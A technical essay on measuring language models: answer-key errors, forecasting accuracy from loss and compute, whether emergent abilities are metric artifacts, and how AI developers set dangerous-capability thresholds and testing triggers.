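A model that scores 92% may have a true error rate of only 1.7%, rather than 8%, because some of the answer keys are wrong. Wrong keys account for a larger share of apparent mistakes in stronger models, so the ceiling they place on scores, like a loss floor, matters most for the strongest models.

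Unlike accuracy, answer loss penalizes a model more for wrong keys when it is more confident in the correct answers. Suppose a model knows every answer and gives the correct choice a probability of 97% and each of the other three 1%. If 6.49% of the keys are wrong, its average loss is 0.33 nats. If it becomes more confident, with 99.7% on the correct choice and 0.1% on each of the others, its loss rises to 0.45 nats, although its accuracy score stays at 93.5%.

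*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) reports a search for bad questions in samples from 15 older benchmarks. The researchers gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 GSM8K questions, 26 were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and one had a wrong answer key. On most of the benchmarks, label problems explained more than half of the models' apparent failures. These counts are lower limits, because the method can't find a question where every model agrees with a wrong key.

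Cleaning the benchmarks also exposed real model mistakes that developers might have dismissed as label noise. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, "it" gets full of ink, and the model has to decide whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models tested got this wrong. A score near the supposed ceiling is therefore poor evidence that the remaining errors are all in the answer key.

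More recent audits differ widely in how much they find that flawed questions and grading lower scores. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI model audited medical questions, and each of its objections was reviewed a second time. Removing the 125 questions that failed both reviews raised all 12 models' scores by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a much larger effect on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written problems. After experts excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. In samples from three other physics benchmarks, the auditors attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to errors in the benchmark or its grader.

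*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out that when the leading systems are within a point of one another, a few percent of wrong labels can decide their order. A model may also do well because it has learned the answer key's mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags suspicious labels using a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. One model that judges the quality of answers agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which could mean that the benchmark's answers were in its training data. A score above the label ceiling should make evaluators suspicious for the same reason.

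### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Developers also use tasks with known answers to forecast what a model will be able to do. An influential early example appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first forecast GPT-4's loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

L(C) = aC^b + c,

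where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the fitted floor. The forecast was accurate.

OpenAI then forecast performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates and fitted

−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k).

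Taking the logarithm of pass rates makes early progress visible. Suppose a model's pass rates on two problems are 90% and 0.1%. If the lower rate doubles to 0.2%, the average pass rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, but the average natural logarithm rises by 0.35.

This formula has no constant for irreducible error. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) gives a derivation of the same form, with the number of parameters N in place of compute. If one particular text accounts for nearly all correct answers, the pass rate is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so −ln(pass rate) is the sum of their losses. Suppose each token's loss is cᵢN^(−α) plus a floor. For a problem that a strong enough model would always solve, the floors are close to zero, which leaves

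pass rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α)),

where c is the sum of the cᵢ. The assumption that one text dominates is doubtful for programs, because many different programs can pass the same tests.

The logarithm also makes the average infinite if any problem has a pass rate of zero, so OpenAI restricted the formula to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. For the forecasts it registered before training ended, it set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* charts the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems, and the forecast for that group was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

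Leaving out problems narrowed the claim considerably. The forecasts showed only that OpenAI could predict improvement on problems that smaller models already solved occasionally, leaving open whether it could predict when a model would start to solve problems that no smaller model had solved. OpenAI suggested that the formula would hold for all of HumanEval, but the forecasts didn't test this. The 15 excluded problems make up 9% of the benchmark, so GPT-4's overall pass rate could differ by up to nine points depending on how it did on them.

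In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) similarly kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by ten points. They then predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. Errors on individual tasks were harder to predict than the average. The selection removed tasks on which small models were only guessing, but those were also the tasks most likely to reveal a new ability.

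### Forecasting accuracy directly from compute

Many forecasts work in two stages, predicting the loss from compute and then accuracy from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors add up across the stages, and fit accuracy to compute directly:

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table gives average relative errors from their comparison of methods.

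| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Direct formula | 1.96% |
| Direct formula with a bend in the curve | 2.71% |
| Two stages, S-shaped link from loss to accuracy | 6.35% |
| Two stages, straight-line link | 6.67% |

In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the simple direct formula had an average error of 4.72% across 12 benchmarks. The errors were largest on tasks where the model has to generate its answer, at 9.67% on GSM8K and 13.43% on LBPP, a programming test. These forecasts also cover a much smaller jump in compute than OpenAI's factor of 1,000.

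The formula assumes that a large enough model would score 100%. To allow for bad questions, Krajewski and colleagues added a constant, E, which caps accuracy at e^(−E). The fitted cap stayed at 100% on seven benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it was 91.2%, which they considered meaningful, although GPT-4 had already scored 95.3% with a different question format. They thought the fitted cap of 51% on WebQS, a set of factual questions, was unlikely to be correct.

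Even so, the error on WebQS fell from 7.28% to 1.26% when they added the constant, just as a fit with an implausible loss floor can still forecast total loss well. The constant may not explain all of the improvement, since they also changed how they fitted the curve. On LBPP, the fitted ceiling was 100%, which leaves the formula unchanged, yet the error still fell by more than half.

A fitted ceiling can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi et al., 2025) tested the Pythia models on 128 GSM8K problems and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. With one attempt, the fitted constant was about 2, which implies a maximum pass rate of about 14% if the paper used natural logarithms. With 100 attempts, the constant was practically zero, which implies a maximum near 100%. Both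 fits used the same questions, so wrong labels can't explain the low ceiling for one attempt.

### Proxy metrics from expert solutions

A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the steps in someone else's solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this to forecast performance without having the model generate anything. They gave each model an expert solution, written in their tests by a stronger language model, and recorded the model's predictions at each of the last 1,000 tokens. They scored these predictions in ten ways, such as the loss, the entropy, or whether the expert's token was among the model's five most probable ones. They combined these scores with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics.

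They first ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult tests such as olympiad programming. A combination of the proxies, fitted on four benchmarks and tested on two others, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual scores. The correlation was 0.36 for loss on general web text and 0.33 for a weighted loss on the expert solutions, so switching from web text to solutions didn't improve the ranking by itself.

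Another test ranked 25 corpora of the kind Heineman and colleagues had used, but checked the ranking against the accuracy of billion-parameter models. The best proxy put more than 85% of corpus pairs in the right order using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute. Ranking the corpora equally well by the small models' own test scores took about 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy. Some of the proxy's advantage may come from choosing it as the best of 80 metrics after seeing the results.

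Finally, they used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, to forecast its accuracy at step 1.4 million. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with a proxy, 5.9 with web-text loss and 5.5 with compute alone. The proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, but it avoided the large misses of the other methods. All these forecasts come from one training run, and none of the experiments covered tasks where a model acts as an agent.

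### When answer loss improves but answers don't

The main objection to answer loss is that it measures how well a model recognizes a correct answer, while users need the model to produce one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, distinguishes the two abilities. In teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens and checks only whether the model predicts the next one, whereas in free generation the model has to continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes.

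A model can score much higher when it ranks the correct answer above the alternatives than when it generates the answer. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) tests models that had learned new facts. The best method scored 95.7% on ranking and 19.6% on generation.

*From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) describes an even clearer case, in which a 3-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on questions about medical images. On the training questions, the loss on correct answers fell from 4.37 to 0.38 nats per token, while the share of generated answers that exactly matched the answer key fell from 57% to 2%. The loss also fell sharply on new questions, so memorization alone doesn't explain the lower loss.

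The model had mostly learned the answers but no longer stopped after giving them. On 97% of the questions it produced a comma-separated list, and in 72% of cases the first item was exactly right. The training examples lacked the end-of-answer token, which probably contributed to the failure. An evaluator who included that token in the answer loss would have had a warning of the problem.

Answer loss can also improve while the probability of a wrong answer rises by more than that of the correct one. Suppose the probability of the correct choice rises from 20% to 30%, and that of one wrong choice from 15% to 40%. The answer loss falls by 0.41 nats, but the most probable choice changes from right to wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) concludes that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because the probabilities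 of wrong choices shift in this way. Evaluators can detect the problem by also tracking those probabilities.

The objection is weaker for models from the same family. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability Pythia models gave to reference solutions predicted their pass rates about as well as compute did. The fitted relationship was stable even when the researchers used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The Pythia models shared a training method and were not fine-tuned, whereas the failures above followed fine-tuning. When Patel and colleagues compared different families, the loss on expert solutions ranked models poorly.

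Answer loss is therefore most useful for following progress within one training run, especially while the model still gets nearly every question wrong. After fine-tuning, or when comparing models from different developers, evaluators also need to score generated answers. When correct answers are rare, they can have the model try each problem many times, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will usually fail a single attempt.

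## How the choice of metric changes claims of emergence

When a test misses a small model's rare successes, an ability can seem to appear suddenly once a larger model succeeds most of the time. Researchers disagree about how many reports of emergence come from this kind of scoring and how many reflect a sudden change in the models.

### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On a typical plot, the score stays near chance over a wide range of training compute, then rises well above chance. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models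 needed 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Factors other than size also affected whether a model beat chance. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion didn't.

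Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their claim, which is that a test requiring a long answer to match exactly can make many small improvements look like a jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose test scores were flat. But they considered exact-match scoring an incomplete explanation, because multiple-choice tests showed jumps too.

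### How a smooth loss produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the objection into a general explanation. Suppose the correct answer has k tokens, and the model's loss on each is l nats when it sees the correct tokens before it. It gives each token a probability of e^(−l), so its chance of producing the whole answer is

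exact-match score ≈ (e^(−l))^k = e^(−kl).

For a single question, this is exact if l is the average loss over the answer's tokens and the model samples from its own probabilities. Over a whole test it is an approximation, and the true score is higher if some questions are much easier than others. The table shows the result for answers of 20 tokens.

| Loss per token (nats) | Probability of each token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
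|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 61% | 7.9 | 0.005% |
| 0.30 | 74% | 5.2 | 0.25% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 1.9 | 13.5% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.0 | 37% |

The number of wrong tokens declines steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero for most of that decline and then rises sharply. At a loss of 0.5 nats, the model would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test with 1,000 questions.

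Multiple-choice scores have a different kind of threshold. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 45% to 55% changes the score from 0 to 1. But this makes the test average jump only if many questions cross 50% at about the same scale.

### Testing the explanation on GPT-3

If the choice of metric causes a jump in performance, the jump should disappear when researchers score the same answers differently. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, the models improved gradually with size.

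They also generated more test questions to detect very low success rates. Even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence that exact matching exaggerated the jump, but four models are too few to establish that the underlying improvement was smooth. The largest model was 26 times the size of the next, and the improvement could have been sudden somewhere between those sizes. Partial credit also includes credit for easy digits, such as the last digit of a product, so gradual progress on those can partly hide a sudden gain on the hard ones.

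"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines which metrics produced the reported jumps on BIG-Bench. Only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics appeared in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labeled by hand. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the cases. When LaMDA was rescored on some of the multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

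Researchers have deliberately produced apparent emergence by changing the metric. They trained small image-compression networks, whose error in reconstructing photographs decreased gradually as the networks grew. When the researchers instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

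Searching through many results can also turn up false jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and results from about 10 model families, or roughly 88,000 combinations. If chance produced a convincing jump in one combination out of 1,000, there would be about 88 false jumps. The same selection problem arises when an evaluator picks the tokens that improved most.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are probably artifacts, not that language models can't have emergent abilities. A jump in exact matches can matter in practice even if the loss fully explains it. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a user would notice if the success rate rose from 2% to 37%. The smooth loss means only that developers could have predicted the jump, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's programming results from the logarithms of pass rates.

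### When noise looks like a stalled ability

Exact matching can also hide an ability that has fully arrived. Suppose each 20-token answer has about seven equally common correct wordings, but the answer key contains only one. The choice of wording then adds about 0.1 nats per token of irreducible loss, or 2 nats for the whole answer. Even a model that always gives a correct answer would match the key only

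e^(−20 × 0.1) = e^(−2) = 13.5% of the time.

A fairer score would count every correct wording. Their total probability under the model is at least e^(−kr), where r is the reducible loss per token. The table compares the two scores.

| Total loss per token | Reducible loss per token | Score with one wording | Score with every correct wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.005% | At least 0.03% |
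| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.8% | At least 13.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 5% | At least 37% |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 11% | At least 82% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 13.5% | 100% |

At 13.5%, the model would have nothing left to learn, and its remaining errors would come from the answer key, which accepts only one wording. An evaluator who saw only these scores might conclude that the ability had emerged and then stalled. The ceiling is higher if one wording is much more common than the others, the model always picks it, and the key usually contains it.

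### Thresholds that survive a continuous metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against a purely metric-based explanation of emergence in large models. It compares models by training loss instead of size. The researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 smaller training runs, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters. All the models had the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and essentially the same design, so their losses were comparable.

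On eight of the 12 tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the math test GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three large models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then began to improve. Models of different sizes had about the same score at the same loss.

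Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics to check whether the loss threshold came from the choice of metric. The probability of the correct choice began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement did not reflect any gain in the ability to answer the questions.

For a question with four options, their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors of the four probabilities, so lower is better. Consider two models that ignore the question:

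- **Always 100% on option A:** the score is 0 when A is correct and 2 otherwise. If each option is correct a quarter of the time, the average is 1.5.
- **Always 25% on each option:** the score is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an expected Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Moving from the first strategy to the second therefore halves the score, even though the model hasn't learned to answer any questions. The models that Du and colleagues tested scored below 0.75 only after their pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

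They make the same objection to the LaMDA results. They had to infer from the size of the published Brier scores that these were averages over the answer options. If that is right, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, and a smooth improvement toward the guessing level would have looked like a gradually growing ability.

The case is weaker for the two math tests. Du and colleagues scored those only by whether the final answer was exactly right, so the formula e^(−kl) could still explain much of the jump. The 2.2-nat figure applies only to their corpus and tokenizer, so a developer with different training data can't use it as a warning level.

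### How the horizontal axis changes the picture

Plotting scores against total loss can also make a steady gain look like a late surge, because total loss includes the irreducible part. As total loss nears that floor, each doubling of compute lowers it by less, so the same gain in score occurs over a smaller drop in loss.

Suppose the floor is 1.8 nats, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss and adds 10 points to a test score.

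| Compute | Total loss | Score | Points gained per 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 30% | |
| 10 | 2.20 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.90 | 60% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.85 | 70% | 20 |

The score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, but when plotted against total loss, its curve is eight times as steep at the end as at the beginning. In general, when the reducible loss follows a power law and the score rises linearly with log compute, the slope against total loss is proportional to 1/(L − E), where L is the total loss and E is the irreducible loss. Plotting the score against the logarithm of the reducible loss would make the line straight again, but this requires a good estimate of E.

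This effect could make the rise after 2.2 nats look steeper in Du and colleagues' plots, and make slow improvement before it harder to see. It probably didn't create the threshold, because a score above chance stays above chance on any horizontal axis. The plots for the other eight tests were also nearly straight lines on the same axis, with correlations of −0.96 to −0.99 between score and loss. If the axis had produced the bend at 2.2 nats, it should have bent those lines too.

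The floor matters more for predicting when a model will reach a threshold. In the example, an ability that appears at a loss of 1.90 requires 1,000 units of compute. If the true floor were 1.85, with the same reducible loss at every level of compute, the ability would require 10,000 units, so an error of 0.05 nats in the floor would make the forecast wrong by a factor of ten.

### Two outcomes at the same size

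Most plots of emergence have only one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to find out what such plots leave out. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size, with different random seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group.

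Variation between seeds can create an apparent critical size. Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful runs score 90%, and the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five model sizes. The average over many seeds climbs steadily from 9% to 81%. Someone with one run per size would see only scores of 0% or 90%, and might mistake the size of the first successful run for the smallest size at which the ability is possible.

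The addition models behaved much like this. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly grew gradually. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead, so there was also a real minimum size. (An attention head is a unit that helps determine which earlier tokens the model uses.) But models had to be larger than this minimum before most runs succeeded.

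To check that exact matching hadn't created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues rescored the models by the highest loss on any token of the answer. The two groups remained under this score, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took existing Qwen2.5 models and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and output layer with random values. They then resumed training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts per mixture. The table shows the results for the model with half a billion parameters.

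| Share of MMLU questions in training | Accuracy across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or more |

At 10%, the loss on MMLU answers also formed separate groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss had one smooth peak across the same runs. A developer who followed only the average loss would not have seen that some runs had failed.

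These groups partly reflect the format of the test. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model near 0% hasn't learned to respond with a valid option. Zhao and colleagues think that learning this format drives the sudden rises on MMLU more generally. Learning the format might also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on the two exams, but not on GSM8K, which isn't a multiple-choice test.

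Format can't explain the results of a third experiment, on grammar. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order. On sentences where only the structural rule gave the right answer, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule and applied it consistently.

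### Why the timing depends on chance

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for the cause of such differences. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, a string of numbers appeared once and then again without its last number, which the model had to supply. For each run, they searched for the first checkpoint where the correct token was the most probable.

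All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned the task, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied widely between seeds. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, also stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints, so the jump wasn't just an effect of counting right and wrong answers. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the change may have been less abrupt than it looks.

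To find out what had changed, the researchers took the model from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of some of its heads with those from just after the jump, leaving everything else the same. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain. Two of the heads had learned patterns that made sense for the task. One attended to the previous token, and the other attended to the token to copy.

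This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the attention patterns made the ability appear earlier. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which could exaggerate the result. But heads chosen using different copying prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as randomly chosen heads would have.

An artificial task with known rules made it possible to test how much the search for the right pattern slowed learning. Each output bit depended on 8 of 16 input bits. An ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but a model with its attention biased toward the correct bits learned the task in under 1,000. Finding the right input bits was therefore the main obstacle. Attention heads start from random values, so different runs can find the pattern at very different times.

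The choice of test questions also affects how sudden the ability looks. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned different copying prompts at different times. Averaging over many prompts would spread out the individual jumps, just as a smooth loss curve can hide tokens that a model learns in steps. These models all had fewer than a billion parameters and the skills were elementary, so we don't know whether attention patterns also determine when large models learn complex skills.

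### Forecasting a jump in a single run

An ability that starts at a random time can still be predicted if some warning appears in the same run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on the ability to continue a repeated sequence, as in the earlier "Tim Rice" example. A network usually develops this ability after one of its attention heads learns to attend to the previous token, so the strength of that head can serve as a warning.

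Howe trained 30 small two-layer models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. They acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The forecast followed a simple rule:

1. Measure how strongly any head in the first layer attends to the previous token, and raise an alarm when the score reaches 0.10.
2. Predict that the ability will appear 825 to 1,125 steps later.

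The alarms went off in almost the same order as the abilities appeared (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the median warning time was 975 steps. A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation but a median warning time of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a jump already under way.

A useful alarm must also not go off when a model won't acquire the ability, so Howe trained models that couldn't acquire it, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm never went off in the first 15 of these runs. In a second language, looking at the previous token was useful even without repetition, and the same alarm went off in all ten runs where the model couldn't acquire the ability.

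A combined rule fixed this by also requiring the model to have started predicting repeated tokens better. The rule had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, although with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

The original rule then passed tests on new models that had not been used to choose it. Its interval was correct for all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and for nine out of ten runs in a new language. It would have failed after other changes, such as halving the learning rate, which more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the ability. Howe found that the ratio between the two steps was more stable than the delay, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. A range based on this ratio was correct for all five runs at a new learning rate.

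These are real forecasts, with dates and error rates, but they cover one simple ability whose precursor was already known. Most abilities have no known precursor. Large developers would also find it hard to measure the false-alarm rate, because they would have to train extra models deliberately kept from learning an ability.

### Which claims hold up

The table compares four claims of emergence under three changes to the measurement.

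| Claim | Different metric | Different tokens or questions | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 suddenly becomes able to do arithmetic at a certain size | The jump mostly disappears with partial credit | Shorter answers make it less abrupt | Not tested |
| Exam scores leave chance level at a loss of about 2.2 nats | The threshold remains on MMLU and C-Eval | Eight easier tests have no threshold | Not tested with repeated runs, though models of different sizes agree |
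| Long addition appears at a critical size | The two groups of runs remain | Not tested on separate digits | The jump remains, but at different sizes |
| Copying appears suddenly during training | The jump remains | The timing varies between prompts | The jump remains, but at different times |

The choice of metric explains some of the best-known examples of emergence, but sudden changes do occur. The least supported claim is that an ability appears at one fixed model size. The clearest real jumps are in narrow skills and small models, where researchers have the resources to repeat the training and look inside the network.

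A reader can check a new claim of emergence in five steps:

1. **Rescore the same answers.** Use a continuous metric and mark the score that guessing would get. If answers are long, compare the jump with e^(−kl).
2. **Look for a false floor or ceiling.** Check that the test has enough questions to detect rare successes, and that the answer key accepts every correct answer.
3. **Change the questions.** Score easy and hard ones separately, and repeat the test on questions that nobody used to find the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends varying the prompts and removing any worked examples from them.
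4. **Change the axis.** Plot the score against log compute as well as loss, and see whether a sharp bend remains.
5. **Repeat the training.** With several seeds at each size, report every run as well as the average. If only one run exists, the plot can show when that model acquired the ability, but not the size at which models in general do.

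## Judging whether a model is near a dangerous-capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. To claim that a model is still below a threshold, the developer has to test it at the right time and interpret low scores correctly. A wrong estimate of the loss floor can delay the tests, and an average can hide a dangerous ability.

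### Thresholds stated in words

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their thresholds mostly in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8) sets one threshold at AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The policy doesn't set a test score for how much help is significant. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

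A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as reached if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double speed would bring 9 × 9 = 81.

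Deciding whether a model has reached such a threshold still takes judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling out the possibility with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous ability, including biology and chemistry. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal evaluations and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out cybersecurity abilities at its highest level, Critical, in an upcoming model called Astra.

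By September 1, OpenAI had run more evaluations and decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this threshold can, given suitable tools and access, discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing the individual steps. OpenAI's first announcement had expressed uncertainty, and it took more than three weeks of further work to reach a conclusion about the model.

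*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind try to tie dangerous-capability thresholds to measurable scores. They start with the ways an attacker could cause severe harm, identify the abilities the attacker would need from a model, and build tasks that represent those abilities. They then match each threshold to a score. If a model scores below it, the developer can make an "inability" argument, which holds that the model is safe because it can't do the harmful task. Forecasts of when a model will reach the score give the developer time to prepare safeguards.

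Few written policies come close to that standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk is tolerable, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The review predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. It graded written commitments, so a company's actual testing could be better or worse than its score.

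### Effective compute as a trigger for testing

Dangerous-capability tests take time to do well. Anthropic once extended its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. But a fixed interval can be too long when models improve quickly, and scheduling tests by raw compute doesn't account for improvements in algorithms and data.

Effective compute is meant to capture both. It converts a better loss into the amount of extra compute that would have produced the same loss with the old training method. Suppose loss falls with compute C according to

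L = E + kC^(−c),

where E is the floor and k and c are constants. If the loss drops from L₁ to L₂, solving for the ratio of the two amounts of compute gives

effective compute multiplier = [(L₁ − E) ÷ (L₂ − E)]^(1/c).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used growth in effective compute to decide when to test their models. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to run evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a fourfold increase, and the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. The companies' later rules don't use any of these thresholds as a general trigger for testing.

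| Developer | Former trigger | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2 times the effective compute | Test when a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold |
| Anthropic | 4 times | Publish a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when a newly released model is "significantly more capable" |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | Test regularly, and when a model shows an exceptional increase in ability |

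Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't predict buffers with confidence using its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

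### One loss, two verdicts

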